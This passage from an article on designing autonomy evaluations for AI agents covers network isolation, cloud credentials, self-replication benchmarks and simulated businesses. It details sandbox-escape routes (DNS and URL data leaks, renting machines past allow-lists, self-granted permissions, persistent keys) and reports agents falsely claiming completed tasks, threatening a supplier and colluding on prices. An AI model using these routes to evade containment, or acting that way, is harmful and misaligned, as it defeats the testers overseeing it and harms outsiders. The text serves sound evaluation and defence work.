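| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 68.6% | 45.4% | 37.1% | 43.8% |

The smallest Nemotron model kept calling tools that it no longer had, and 66% of its shell-only runs on Terminal-Bench ended after such a call. The largest did slightly better with the shell alone and cost less to run. Size does not fully explain the results, because Mistral's model lost 23 points on the software bugs, where a third of its shell-only runs ended before it had edited any file. Its gain on Terminal-Bench was only six tasks and was not statistically significant. The ready-made tools also came with automatic checks after each edit, which may account for part of their benefit. *UniACE* likewise found that the tool interface affects scores. A tester who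 wants a model's best result should therefore try a shell both with and without ready-made tools.

Taking away every means of running code can greatly reduce a model's performance. *AutoformBench* (2026) tested two models on writing mathematics in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. With all their tools, one model solved 36 to 38 of the 72 problems and the other solved 43 or 44. When they could only read and write files, each solved one. Removing only the interactive Lean session or only the library search made little difference, as can happen when one tool can replace another. Removing the tool that compiles the project lowered scores more, especially for one model.

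## Network access, from no connection to the open internet

An agent's network connection determines how much of the outside world its tools can reach. The settings below run roughly from least to most access, starting with a machine that has no connection and ending with an ordinary internet connection. Testers can combine them, for instance by giving an agent both stored web pages and access to software packages.

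### Sealed machines and stored pages

With no network, only the scaffold's commands and their results should cross the sandbox boundary. Every run starts from the same state, so testers can compare scores from runs months apart. But the agent scores zero on any task that needs an outside service, and it may also do badly on other tasks because it can't look things up online, as programmers routinely do. This setting tends to fail through testers' mistakes, such as forgetting a library that the task needs or leaving on a web search tool that runs outside the sandbox.

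Testers can partly make up for the lack of a connection by copying manuals and reference pages into the sandbox. The agent can then look up how a command works without any outside traffic. But the choice of documents can reveal part of the solution. For example, if the sandbox contains the manual for one obscure library, the agent can probably guess that it should use that library. The manual may also describe a different version from the one installed.

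A web snapshot is a larger store of saved pages, usually with a search engine that covers only those pages. The agent types queries and opens results much as it would on the web, but its requests never leave the tester's machine. It can compare sources, but it cannot open a real account or read a page that nobody saved. A snapshot can make a task too easy if the tester built a small collection around the answer, or too hard if it lacks a page that the agent reasonably tries to open.

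### Package proxies and allow-lists

A package proxy is a server that the tester places between the sandbox and a public index of software packages. When the agent installs a package, the proxy fetches it and passes it on. This lets the agent do much of ordinary programming without access to the rest of the web. New package versions come out over time, so a tester who wants repeatable results has to limit the proxy to releases from before a fixed date.

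A package proxy can let unwanted files into the sandbox, because almost anyone can publish a package and a package can contain any kind of file. One might include a solution to the task, and many run their publisher's code when the agent installs them. The proxy also has to refuse uploads, or an agent with a publishing account could release a package that strangers then install. The proxy itself is also a target, because it has the internet connection that the sandbox lacks.

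An allow-list lets traffic through only to the listed addresses. It suits a task with known needs, such as renting a server from a particular cloud company. Such a test does not show whether the agent would have found a suitable company by itself, because the tester has already picked one.

Allow-lists can be too narrow or too wide. Web pages often load scripts and images from other addresses, so a listed site may not work properly. A listed site can also give the agent access to much more than the tester expected. A code-hosting site carries files and messages from millions of people, and a translation or archiving service may fetch any page the agent names. Even if connections are blocked, an agent can leak data if the sandbox can still look up addresses. Looking up "x.example.org" may send that name, through other servers, to a server controlled by the owner of example.org, so an agent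 could send data there by putting it in place of the "x".

### Why "read-only" is hard to enforce

Read-only browsing is meant to let the agent open any page without posting, buying or registering. The agent has to search the real web and handle real pages, but the test cannot measure anything that requires an account. In HTTP, the protocol browsers use, a GET request asks for a page and a POST request submits data. The simplest way to enforce read-only browsing is to allow GET and block POST, which appears to permit reading and prevent writing.

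By convention, a GET request should not change anything important, but each website's developers decide what its links do. Opening a link can confirm an email address, cancel a subscription or register a vote. If the agent is logged in, opening a badly designed link might delete something from its account.

A GET request also carries data outwards, because the agent can write any text into the address. If it opens "example.org/?note=hello", the owner of example.org receives the note. *WebRetriever* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a test of web agents on live sites, uses the requests an agent triggers for scoring, because they contain search terms and filters that screenshots can miss. Restricting the agent to a fixed list of pages limits how much data it can send but does not stop it from sending any. The choice of one page out of 1,024 can convey 10 bits to anyone who sees the visits, and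 a series of visits conveys more.

Blocking POST requests also stops some ordinary reading, since many sites use them for searches or to load content. *EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which an agent had to enter a destination, a place of residence and a trip cost into a booking form to get a travel-insurance quote. A filter that checks only the type of request can't distinguish a request for a quote from a purchase. On an encrypted connection, the filter can't detect the type of request, only roughly which site the agent is contacting, unless the tester configures the sandbox so that the filter can decrypt the traffic.

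In a tighter arrangement, the tester runs a page-fetching service that opens only addresses returned by a search engine, not ones the agent writes. The agent has no accounts and receives only the text of each page. This blocks the simplest ways of sending data out, though search queries still leave the sandbox. It also rules out pages that require clicking. Testers who report "read-only" access should therefore say how they enforced it.

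### The open internet

With an unrestricted connection, the agent can post messages, register for services and contact strangers. A tester can then see whether it completes a real sign-up, including the company's current checks. Testers can use imitations of those services instead, but these have their own weaknesses.

Open internet access makes runs hard to repeat, and one run can affect the next. For example, a website's ban on an account may still apply in the next run, or a later run may find the reply to a question the agent posted on a public forum. The statistical bounds for repeated trials assume that the runs are independent, which is hard to defend when they share a website that keeps changes from earlier runs. The most serious failure is an out-of-scope action, in which the agent affects a person or system unrelated to the test.

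### Live and stored pages compared

*UniACE* compares the same models on the live web and on a snapshot. It describes every benchmark as a set of instructions, tools and an environment, and runs them all with one scaffold. Each task gets a fresh, isolated environment and keeps its original success criterion. The study converted seven benchmarks covering 24 domains to this form and tested 15 models in more than 400,000 runs.

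Changing the scaffold and tool interface changed scores substantially on the same tasks. On database tasks, GPT-3.5-Turbo rose from a published 36.7% to 63.3%. The researchers attribute most of the gain to structured tool calls, which replaced actions written as text that the software sometimes failed to parse. DeepSeek-V3.2 fell by 11 to 36 points on three sets of customer-service tasks. On a set of retail tasks, GPT-4o had led GPT-3.5-Turbo by 61.2% to 20.0%, but trailed it by 28.7% to 55.7% under the shared scaffold. Prompts and other parts of the scaffold also changed, so these comparisons do not isolate the effect of the tool interface.

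The scaffold can also change the result when web access is identical. The researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Flash one question on the live web, with the same search tools but two scaffolds. With the benchmark's own scaffold, the agent stopped after three of its 20 permitted steps and answered "I do not know", which its instructions gave as an option. With the shared scaffold, it found the answer in five steps, or in eight when the search results came without text extracts.

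For the matched comparison, the researchers ran the same model and shared scaffold with live access and with a snapshot. They used web-search questions from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) and tasks from MultiAgentBench in which agents read scientific papers and propose a research idea. The last two columns give the average amount of text the model processed per task, in thousands of tokens (words or parts of words).

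| Tasks and model | Score, live | Score, snapshot | Input, live | Input, snapshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 24.5% | 59.0% | 126.9 | 16.9 |
| BFCL, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.0% | 78.5% | 66.2 | 36.8 |
| MultiAgentBench, Llama 3.1 70B | 26.3% | 33.3% | 141.5 | 51.7 |
| MultiAgentBench, GPT-4o mini | 30.6% | 68.3% | 181.3 | 184.4 |

The snapshot score was 7 to 38 points higher in all four cases. The gain varied widely by model, so the gaps between models also depended on the setting. Gemini 2.5 Flash led Qwen3 by 46.5 points on the live web but by only 19.5 on the snapshot, while GPT-4o mini's lead over Llama grew from 4.3 points on the live web to 35 on the snapshot. Shorter pages may have helped Qwen3, which processed far less text with the snapshot, but they can't explain GPT-4o mini's gain, because it processed about the same amount in both settings.

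The MultiAgentBench figures come from ratings between 1 and 5, converted so that the lowest rating counts as 20%. Llama's 26.3% therefore corresponds to an average rating of about 1.3, close to the bottom of the scale. Llama scored 80.8 and GPT-4o mini 84.1 in the original benchmark, which used a different scale. *UniACE* attributes the drop from those figures to the live scores to the scaffold, though some of it could come from the conversion.

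### Where the snapshot run succeeded and the live run failed

The researchers examined three BFCL questions that an agent answered correctly with the snapshot but wrongly, or not at all, on the live web. One asked who was the richest billionaire, according to Forbes in April 2025, from the country that produces the world's most expensive tea. The expected answer was Zhang Yiming of China. On the live web, the agent answered Zhong Shanshan, who had topped an older ranking and whose name appeared in a Wikipedia extract in the search results. When the researchers removed the extracts, the agent had to open pages itself, and the Forbes site repeatedly rejected its requests. The agent reached its limit of 20 steps and answered Changpeng Zhao, the only candidate in an article it could read in full.

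With the snapshot, the agent gave the expected answer after reading a stored record of 176 characters. According to the record, Zhang had moved up to second place on a wealth ranking, which does not by itself show that he was the richest person in China. The snapshot may therefore have helped partly because it contained fewer wrong candidates. If so, the correct answer is weaker evidence of research skill than it appears.

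Another question required the agent to identify the current headmaster of Worth School, an English secondary school. The snapshot contained a page naming the current headmaster and another announcing his successor, so the agent could tell the two apart. On the live web, the school's site refused every request. The agent came across the right name but could not confirm it and ran out of steps.

The remaining question asked for the spouse of the mayor of a fighter's hometown. The expected answer was based on Rochester, New York, as Jon Jones's hometown, but the live search pointed to Endicott, New York. The agent then looked for the spouse of Endicott's mayor and found nothing. The question is arguably at fault, but the problem didn't show up with the snapshot because its stored pages matched the expected answer.

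The researchers chose these cases to illustrate how live runs can fail, so the cases don't show how often each problem occurs. They also caution that the gap between live and snapshot scores doesn't isolate the effect of the web's instability. A snapshot also changes which pages exist and how the agent sees them. For the BFCL questions, the researchers saved the pages that the benchmark listed as its sources, added other search results and some irrelevant text, and had a language model summarise the content. The agent therefore searched a small, tidy collection that was likely to contain the answer. A live page about the tea, by contrast, came to about 13,000 characters and opened with menus and links.

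### Four kinds of web access on 25 tasks

Huang and colleagues compared several kinds of live access. Their benchmark has 77 everyday tasks, such as comparing products and planning trips. A language model rates each part of the agent's work from 1 to 5, using written criteria and checks of the web pages the agent cites. To pass, the work needs an overall score of at least 85% and no part rated below 3. They ran GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, on 25 of the tasks under four settings. They reported scores for all four settings but pass rates for only two.

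| Setting | Browser | Network access from the shell | Score | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary machine, search only | No | Blocked | 77.4% | 32.0% |
| Ordinary machine, computer use | Yes | Blocked | 78.4% | 32.0% |
| Container, 3,000 seconds | No | Full | 79.0% | Not given |
| Container, 900 seconds | No | Full | 73.5% | Not given |

Computer use changed how the agent worked. With it, the agent sorted lists by price, changed a shop's language and currency, and in one run got past a bot check. But it passed eight of the 25 tasks, the same number as without computer use. The largest difference in the table came from cutting the container's time limit from 3,000 to 900 seconds, which lowered the score by 5.5 points.

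The standard error of a 32% pass rate on 25 tasks is √(0.32 × 0.68 / 25), or about 9 points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 14% to 50%. If the two sets of runs were independent, the difference between their pass rates would have a standard error of about 13 points. Using the same tasks in both settings usually makes the comparison more precise, by an amount that depends on how many tasks passed under one setting and failed under the other. If there were four such tasks, two in each direction, the standard error of the difference would be 8 points. A tie would then be unsurprising even if computer use raised or lowered the true pass rate by 15 points.

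The equal pass rates are therefore weak evidence that a browser makes no difference on these tasks, and weaker evidence about autonomy tests. Most everyday research is possible through search alone, but an agent that has to register with a hosting company may be unable to start without a browser. The four settings also didn't include a sealed machine. The container runs can't show how much an open shell connection helps, because they differed from the search-only runs both in where the agent ran and in what its shell could reach.

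### What live access costs in measurement

On the live web, an agent may find the answer to a task instead of working it out. In the experiment by Mak and colleagues, the agents that took answers from a benchmark's public grading scripts needed only a connection to the site hosting those scripts. Each solution posted online also makes the task easier for later models. A sealed sandbox prevents such lookups, but the model may have learned the answer in training. In *Emergence WebVoyager*, Akkil, Allaham and colleagues (2026) audited WebVoyager, a widely used set of 643 tasks on live websites. They judged about 15% of the tasks too easy to test browsing, often because a model could recall the answer as a well-known fact, such as the men's 100 metres world record.

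Pages also change between runs. More than 75 of the WebVoyager tasks contained fixed dates, and many of these have passed, so agents can no longer book the hotel stays they describe. Testers have moved the dates forward by different amounts, which changes the difficulty because an agent may have to click through a calendar month by month. One group of testers dropped 55 tasks as impossible and another dropped 3, but Akkil and colleagues found that many of the 55 were merely difficult.

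Huang and colleagues measured how quickly changes to web pages can affect a score. They rescored a fixed set of finished work against the current versions of the pages it cited. The average score fell from 69.0% to 63.0% after 20 days and 61.4% after 30. Scores for another fixed set varied by less than one point when scoring was repeated without a delay, so changes to the pages probably caused most of the fall. When they ran three agents again 30 days later and scored the new work promptly, scores did not consistently decline and the agents stayed in the same order. Testers can therefore still compare agents on the live web if they run and score them at about the same time.

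Redesigning a website can affect how an agent performs even if the information on the site stays the same. In *TIMEWARP*, Ishmam and Marino (2026) built six versions of each of three websites, imitating different eras of web design, and set the same 231 goals on every version. Agents that worked from images of the pages were more vulnerable to the changes than agents that read the underlying text. A snapshot preserves only one design, so testing on it can't show whether an agent would cope with a redesign.

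Testers disagree about how to score an agent that is blocked by a bot check. In some WebVoyager evaluations they counted a blocked page as the agent's failure, but in many they did not report how they counted it. Akkil and colleagues let a human solve the check when the task requires that site, and allow retries only after outside faults such as an outage. Those rules make sense for a test of browsing, but in an autonomy test getting past the check may be part of the task.

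Results also vary by location. The sports site ESPN may leave ice hockey off its home page in some countries, and visitors from the European Union often have to respond to a cookie notice before they can read anything. Akkil and colleagues recommend running every agent from an American network address. That makes scores easier to compare, but the scores then measure performance on the web as it appears from the United States.

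Together, these choices can make a large difference to an agent's score on a live test. Akkil and colleagues measured a 68.6% success rate for OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent, where OpenAI had reported 87% on WebVoyager. But Akkil and colleagues had replaced easy tasks with harder ones and failed any answer found on the wrong website, and OpenAI had removed an undisclosed number of tasks. Because the tests differed, the gap is little evidence that either figure was wrong.

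### Static resources or live tests

METR has leaned towards fixed resources. Its researcher Beth Barnes, answering questions about tasks METR was collecting from outsiders, wrote that a task should ideally come with local copies of the documentation and no general internet access, so that its difficulty doesn't change if somebody posts a solution online. She also expected METR to keep the full details of some tasks private, which protects against leaks through both training data and search.

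The case for live tests is that stored pages leave out much of what makes the web difficult. Akkil and colleagues point to date pickers, pop-ups and endlessly scrolling pages, which are often missing from imitation sites. Agents can't freely explore saved copies of real sites, either. Dong and colleagues argue that tests on stored pages leave a gap between benchmark scores and real performance, and built their own test from 1,550 tasks on 800 live websites. When a change to a page breaks a task, they plan to replace the task with one of matching difficulty. They sort tasks into three broad bands of difficulty by the number of steps a human needed, so a replacement could still be easier or harder for an agent.

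Barnes's argument is convincing for programming tasks, where a live connection adds little to what the test measures. It doesn't apply to tasks such as opening an account with a hosting company, because a saved copy of the sign-up form cannot show whether the real service would reject the agent. Tests of that ability need either a live service or a good imitation of one.

Testers who use the live web can estimate how much it has changed by rerunning an older model alongside each new one. If the older model's score has fallen by ten points since its first test, the web or the test has probably become harder, and testers need to account for that when interpreting the new model's score. To measure how much the web's instability lowers an agent's score, they would also need a fairer snapshot than the one in *UniACE*. It would contain the raw pages as the live tool returned them, without summaries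 or added sources, and the same model would need to use it on the same day as the live web.

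## Cloud accounts, credentials and computing power

An agent that has to run its own copy of a large language model needs a machine with powerful graphics processors, which few sandboxes have. It can rent one from a cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) if it has an account. Cloud providers accept orders from programs as well as people, so an agent with a shell, a network connection and a key to the account can rent machines without opening a web page.

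### How one account produces more access

A program orders a machine by sending the cloud provider a request signed with a key. The provider checks that the key is valid and that its permissions cover the request, then starts the machine and adds the cost to the account's bill. Programs can use similar requests to store files, open a machine to connections from the internet, or create new users and keys for the account.

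An agent with a cloud account can get around the sandbox's network restrictions by renting a machine. Even if the sandbox's allow-list contains only the cloud provider's addresses, the agent can run commands on the rented machine, which normally has its own connection to the open internet. The agent is also the administrator of that machine, which the tester's software may not monitor. Because cloud providers usually charge after use, the account also lets the agent spend on credit. Any new keys the agent creates may keep working after the tester cancels the original one.

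An access grant that lists an "AWS account" is incomplete unless it also lists the account's permissions. The permission to change permissions matters most, because an agent that has it can give itself all the others. Narrower permissions can also lead to wider ones. For example, an agent may have no right to read a database but be able to start a machine whose programs can read it. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) describes a similar route through the automated pipelines that test and release software. An agent in a sandbox can trigger a pipeline, which then runs with credentials the agent lacks.

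### Ready account, restricted key or no account

| What the agent receives | What a success shows | What the test leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| A ready account with full permissions | The agent can choose, rent and set up machines | Registering, paying and passing the provider's checks |
| A key restricted to certain actions | The agent can do a specified job, such as installing software on a machine of a set size | Registration and payment, and most choices about what to rent |
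| A network connection but no account | The agent can obtain computing power for itself | Little, but a failure at sign-up hides the agent's skill at later steps |

Giving the agent a cloud account suits a test of technical skill. The ARC Evals agents had one for the GPT-J task, so they must have failed it for other reasons. If the agent has to get its own account, the result also depends on whether the tester supplies an email address, a phone number and a means of payment, which sign-up usually requires.

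In 2023, an independent programmer repeated nine of the twelve ARC Evals tasks with fewer accounts. The new agent, also built on GPT-4, had AWS and Twilio accounts but no debit card, email address, or credentials for PayPal, LinkedIn, Twitter or 2Captcha, a service that solves bot checks. It completed all four tasks that at least one of the original agents had completed, and it created a Bitcoin wallet, which none of them had done. It did worse on the GPT-J task than one of the original agents, which had earned partial credit.

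These successes show that a GPT-4 agent could do those five tasks without a card or an email address, but none of the five obviously needs either. The comparison therefore provides almost no evidence about how much a card or an email address helps on tasks that do need them. The extra success doesn't suggest that having fewer accounts helps, either, because the programmer wrote a different scaffold with a full Chrome browser, spent two or three hours improving the prompt while working through the tasks, and could edit the agent's commands and their results. The only edits the programmer reported kept the agent within one folder. An informal reproduction like this can still show that an earlier score was not the limit of the model's ability, because one better run is enough to show that.

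### RepliBench

*RepliBench* (2025), AISI's benchmark of replication abilities, tests both account sign-up and the steps that follow. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues worked backwards from an AI system copying itself across the internet to the abilities this would require. They adapted fault tree analysis, an engineering method that breaks a failure down into the events needed to cause it. This gave them 86 tasks in 20 families, covering four areas: obtaining the model's weights, obtaining money or computing power, installing working copies on new machines, and keeping access to those machines for long periods.

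Every *RepliBench* task ran in a sandbox. According to the AI Security Institute's announcement, the testers simulated external services "where possible", including cloud providers and payment processors. The AWS sign-up task came with simulated email and text-message verification, and the agent dealt with simulated people in tasks about raising money. The announcement does not identify any outside service as real. Passing the sign-up task therefore shows that an agent can handle the forms and codes, but not that Amazon would accept it as a customer.

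Black and colleagues reported results for five models using pass@10, the chance that at least one of ten attempts at a task succeeds. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

pass@10 = 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the five models, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, and on 9 of the 20 in their hardest variants. The score is the chance of at least one success in ten attempts, so a model could reach 50% on a task by succeeding in about 6.7% of attempts, which means failing more than nine times out of ten.

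Whether ten attempts are reasonable depends on the task. An agent that makes a mistake on a sign-up form can usually fill it in again until the provider blocks the agent. An agent that sets off an alarm while copying its weights may not get another attempt, so the single-attempt rate is more informative for that task.

The models were good at tasks with well-defined interfaces, such as navigating a cloud provider's website, renting suitably sized machines and making cryptocurrency payments. They could also copy weights past simple security measures. They had more trouble setting up an agent that would keep running reliably on a new machine, and they failed completely at the identity check, which required them to produce matching images of a person and an identity document. AISI expected later models to do much better at the identity check because image generators had improved since its tests.

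Some failures had little to do with ability. Models claimed to have finished tasks without taking any action, or skipped subtasks that seemed unethical. They also refused to continue after recognising that the environment was simulated, so a simulated cloud can lower a score as well as raise it.

AISI mainly uses RepliBench to argue that if a model can't perform all of the component tasks, it probably can't replicate by itself. Success on every task wouldn't prove that a model can replicate, because the benchmark never requires an agent to carry out the whole sequence. AISI's argument also depends on the agent having no way around a failed step. A human accomplice could pass an identity check for the agent, and Black and colleagues warn that replication could soon become possible "with human assistance".

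### Replication results since RepliBench

The Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores date from April 2025 and are now mainly of historical interest. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives later results on 11 of the 20 task families. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models had exceeded 60%. These are average success rates over ten repeats, so they can't be compared with pass@10. For example, a model with a 60% chance of success on every task would have a pass@10 of 99.99%.

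The top models in 2025 were best at obtaining money and computing power and weaker at installing copies of themselves and keeping access to machines. A tester who supplied a ready account therefore often removed a step that these models could do. But if the provider required identity documents, the ready account removed the step that had stopped every model in the original tests. The AI Security Institute describes all of these tasks as simplified versions of the real actions. Its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that even a perfect score would not establish that a model could replicate in the real world, or that it would try.

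Newer models have done better on a different kind of test. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (May 2026), Air, Volkov and colleagues tested whether agents could break into a deliberately vulnerable machine and leave a working language model running on it. Excluding runs in which the model refused, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 81% of the time, GPT-5.4 33% and the older Claude Opus 4 6%. If refusals count as failures, the rates fall to 72.5% for Opus 4.6 and 14.6% for GPT-5.4. The Claude and GPT agents installed an open-weight model because they had no access to their own weights. Each machine had one easy flaw and no defences, so the rates would probably be much lower against a well-protected company.

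The same experiment offers some evidence on how much it matters whether an agent is given a machine or has to obtain one. Air and colleagues cite earlier work by Pan and colleagues, in which an open-weight Qwen model that already had access to the target replicated in 70% of attempts. A newer and larger Qwen model, which had to break in first, replicated in 19%. Most of the newer model's failures came after it had gained the access that the earlier model started with, so access doesn't explain the whole gap. The newer model gained full control of the target in 64% of runs and replicated in only about three in ten of those.

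These may not be the latest results, since *Evolutionary AI Control* (2026) reports that Anthropic has also run contained self-replication tests. Developers now give such results less weight when deciding on safeguards and releases. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic dropped replication from the capability thresholds for one of its higher safeguard levels, and that OpenAI no longer treats it as a category that can hold up a release.

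### Credentials that commands inherit

When a shell starts a program, it passes on named values called environment variables. Developers often keep keys there because cloud providers' software looks for them automatically. Every command the agent runs can then use those keys, even if the task doesn't involve them. Commands can also read keys from files in the user's home folder. Goel calls access that comes with the environment "ambient authority".

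Suppose a tester asks an agent to check whether a downloaded program works. The agent runs the program's test script, which inherits the tester's AWS key as an environment variable. If someone has planted a line in the script that sends environment variables to an outside address, the key is sent too. The agent has done what the tester asked, and nobody has exploited a software flaw.

Goel ran a small test of inherited credentials with an agent built on GPT-5.1. In all ten runs, secrets from the environment leaked into the agent's output, logs or network requests. After Goel removed the secrets from the environment, none leaked in ten runs, and the agent still completed its task every time. Ten runs without a leak would alone be compatible with a leak rate of up to 26%, but the result is more convincing because the agent no longer had the secrets to leak. The unchanged success rate is harder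 to generalise because the task evidently didn't need the secrets. Goel leaves tasks that do need wider authority to future work.

Inherited credentials can also invalidate an autonomy score. An agent that runs on a tester's own computer, as in the 2023 reproduction, may be able to use accounts that the written grant doesn't list. If it then rents a server, its score reflects the tester's account. Testers can prevent this by starting the shell with an empty environment, adding only the keys in the grant, and checking from inside the sandbox which accounts the agent can use.

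### Limits on an account, and what they hide

A tester might give the agent narrow permissions, such as letting it start and stop one type of machine but not create keys, read other users' files or change permissions. This closes most of the routes from one kind of access to another, so the tester can't learn whether the agent would have found or used them. Tight limits can also interfere with the task. When Goel restricted an agent to an approved list of tools, the share of runs with actions beyond the task fell from 40% to zero, but task success also fell, from 70% to 60%.

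If a key expires after an hour, a thief has little time to use it. But any machine the agent rented during that hour keeps running, and the agent may have set up another way to log in to it, so the tester has to shut down the machines as well. Short expiry also makes it hard to measure whether an agent can keep itself going for days, which is one of RepliBench's four areas. A tester can renew the key automatically, but then the agent doesn't have to deal with losing it.

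*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that organisations limit replication by capping resources, the number of agents and total spending. If an agent can run at most n machines, each costing c per hour, for T hours, it can spend at most n × c × T on them. For example, four machines at $3 an hour for ten hours cost at most $120. An alert that goes off when spending passes a threshold is weaker than a cap because billing records can arrive hours late. During a six-hour delay, an agent running 50 machines at the same price would spend another $900.

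A test with a quota can't show how far the agent could expand without one. If a model needs eight graphics processors and the quota allows four, even a highly skilled agent will fail to run it. Equal quotas also don't guarantee equal conditions. On AISI's cybersecurity tasks, AISI's best scaffold reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the text-processing budget that a less refined scaffold needed.

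A hard quota can also hide whether an agent would obey a limit it could break. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) lists disregard for resource quotas among the risks of self-replication, and tests agents while an automated process periodically takes computing resources away from them. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) gives agents a managed cluster (a pool of machines run as one system) and counts the copies they make while trying to keep a service running. Both tests can show what an agent does with computing power it already has, but not whether it could acquire any. To test obedience, a tester can state a low limit in the instructions, enforce a higher one through the provider and record every request above the lower limit.

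Opening a new cloud account for each run keeps the agent away from the tester's other machines and data, and stops leftovers from one run affecting the next. But because the new account is empty, testers can't see what the agent would do in a real organisation's account, with forgotten machines to take over and other people's keys to find. A separate account also doesn't protect outsiders, whom the agent could still attack from a rented machine.

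**Keys held outside the sandbox.** The agent can send its requests to a trusted program outside the sandbox, which checks them, adds the key and passes them to the provider. METR's platform handles model calls this way. The agent can't leak a key it never receives, though it can still misuse any action the program allows. This setup doesn't test whether the agent can find and manage credentials, which was an obstacle for the ARC Evals agents. It also can't fully test replication, because a copy on another machine would have no key and might not be able to reach the program that holds it.

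## Payment methods, identities and contact with real people

An agent that needs a cloud account has to sign up as a customer, and companies want to know who their customers are and how they will pay. Whether an agent can act alone therefore often depends on whether it has money and an identity it can use, however good it is at the technical work.

### How the items depend on one another

A hosting company asks for an email address, a phone number and a payment card, and each of these comes from another company with its own requirements. The email provider may ask for a phone number. The phone company requires payment and, in many countries, proof of identity. A bank must verify a customer's identity before issuing a card, and it usually sends security codes to a phone or an email address. An agent that starts with none of these items may therefore be unable to get any one of them without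 first having another.

Most people have a legal identity and a document that proves it. A company also has a legal identity, but people have to register the company and answer for it. An AI system has neither a legal identity nor such a document, so when it gets a payment method, an early step normally involves a person, such as a tester, a willing helper or somebody whose details a criminal has stolen.

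Some items give an agent more access than others. Many services reset passwords by sending a code to a phone, so a tester who lends an agent a personal phone number may also be giving it access to every account tied to that number. A seller may treat a payment card as partial evidence of identity, because the bank has already checked the holder. A grant that lists only "a phone number and a card" can therefore also give the agent access to the tester's accounts and help it pass identity checks.

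### Ways to grant money

| Grant | What it measures | Who bears a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Play money | Planning and trading under the simulation's rules | Nobody, apart from the cost of running the test |
| Prepaid or capped card | Buying from real sellers within a limit | The tester, up to the cap, and sellers who have to handle mistaken orders |
| Real balance | Managing money over weeks or months | The tester, possibly beyond the balance if the agent can sign contracts or buy on credit |
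| Requirement to earn | Whether the agent can pay its own way | The tester, and any customers or workers the agent treats badly |

Testers may give the agent a starting balance and tell it to make a profit. The result depends partly on the size of the balance, because a larger one lets the agent make more mistakes before it runs out of money. Testers can cap each purchase or total spending. With only a cap of $80 per order, an agent with $1,000 could still spend $960 in twelve orders.

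A test of whether an agent can support itself also has to include the cost of running the model. An agent that earns $20 a day and uses $30 of computing power a day is losing money, even if its bank balance is rising because the tester pays the computing bill.

### Ways to grant an identity

An agent given an open network connection but no identity must complete every step itself. This setup most closely matches an uncontrolled system, but the agent may be able to succeed only by lying to a real company, and it may be illegal for a tester to allow that under identity and payment laws.

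A disclosed AI account names a responsible organisation and states that an AI system operates the account. The people the agent deals with can then decide whether to continue. A test with such an account measures what an agent can do when it discloses that it is an AI, which may be less than it could do by posing as a person.

When an agent uses the evaluator's own account, the test covers only the steps after sign-up, because the account already has a payment history and has passed the provider's checks. If the agent breaks the provider's rules, the evaluator may lose the account and have to pay for any damage.

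Giving an agent an invented human identity lets testers measure how outsiders treat it when they believe it is human. This harms nobody in a simulation, but on a real service the tester has decided in advance to deceive everyone the agent meets, and those people are harmed if they rely on somebody who doesn't exist.

### A simulated business

In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) tested whether agents could run a vending machine business over many simulated weeks. Both work at Andon Labs, an AI safety company that Petersson co-founded. The agent starts with $500 of play money and pays a $2 daily fee. It can search the web, send email, take notes and instruct a second agent that stocks the machine and collects cash.

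To find stock, the agent looks up wholesalers and emails them. If an address belongs to a real wholesaler, GPT-4o writes a reply based on information about that company. The agent pays by giving an account number, so it doesn't need to open an account or get a card. A formula calculates each day's sales from the price, the weather, the day of the week and the variety of products. Customers in this version cannot talk to the agent.

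Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages, and the score was its final net worth, including unsold stock. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,218 and o3-mini $907. One human reached $844 in a single five-hour attempt. But Sonnet's worst run ended with $476 and no sales, and only one of the ten runs by Sonnet and o3-mini finished with more than $500 in cash. Cash matters more for an autonomy test, because an agent can't pay for hosting with unsold stock.

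Net worth also excluded the cost of running the model. Most runs processed about 25 million tokens. At a hypothetical price of $3 per million, that would cost $75, or about 4% of Sonnet's average gain, 18% of o3-mini's, and nearly all of the $82 gained by GPT-4o mini.

Backlund and Petersson also varied how much money they gave GPT-4o mini. With $100 instead of $500, the agent sold far fewer items, because the daily fee left it less time to place an order. With $2,500 it sold slightly more, though the runs varied too much to support a firm conclusion. Removing the daily fee did not increase sales, and the agent often just waited for the next day.

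Most failures began with a small mistake about a delivery. The agent assumed that stock had arrived on the morning of the expected date, tried to load the machine too early and then misinterpreted the error. In one run, Sonnet declared the business closed, found that its account was still being charged the $2 fee and tried to report a cybercrime to the FBI. Claude 3.5 Haiku sent a supplier increasingly extreme legal threats over goods that the supplier had in fact delivered. In a test with working email, real people would have received those messages.

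According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the benchmark's second version lasts a full simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and refund demands. Its score is the final cash balance, averaged over five runs. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* gives $3,591 for GPT-5.2, $5,478 for Gemini 3 and $8,017 for Claude Opus 4.6. TechFeed reported that Claude Opus 5 had averaged $11,182 by July 2026. That is about 18% of the $63,000 that Andon Labs estimates a strong human strategy could earn, a figure that does not come from a person taking the test.

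In an "Arena" version, several agents run competing vending machines and can email and pay one another. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a July round in which GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it. Sol finished first with about $7,400, ahead of Opus 5 with about $7,000. Other researchers have since built simulations of online shops and a supermarket, and *AutoVend* (2026) lists these alongside its own vending benchmark.

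### A real shop

For *Project Vend* in 2025, Anthropic partnered with Andon Labs to have an agent built on Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop consisted of a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for checkout.

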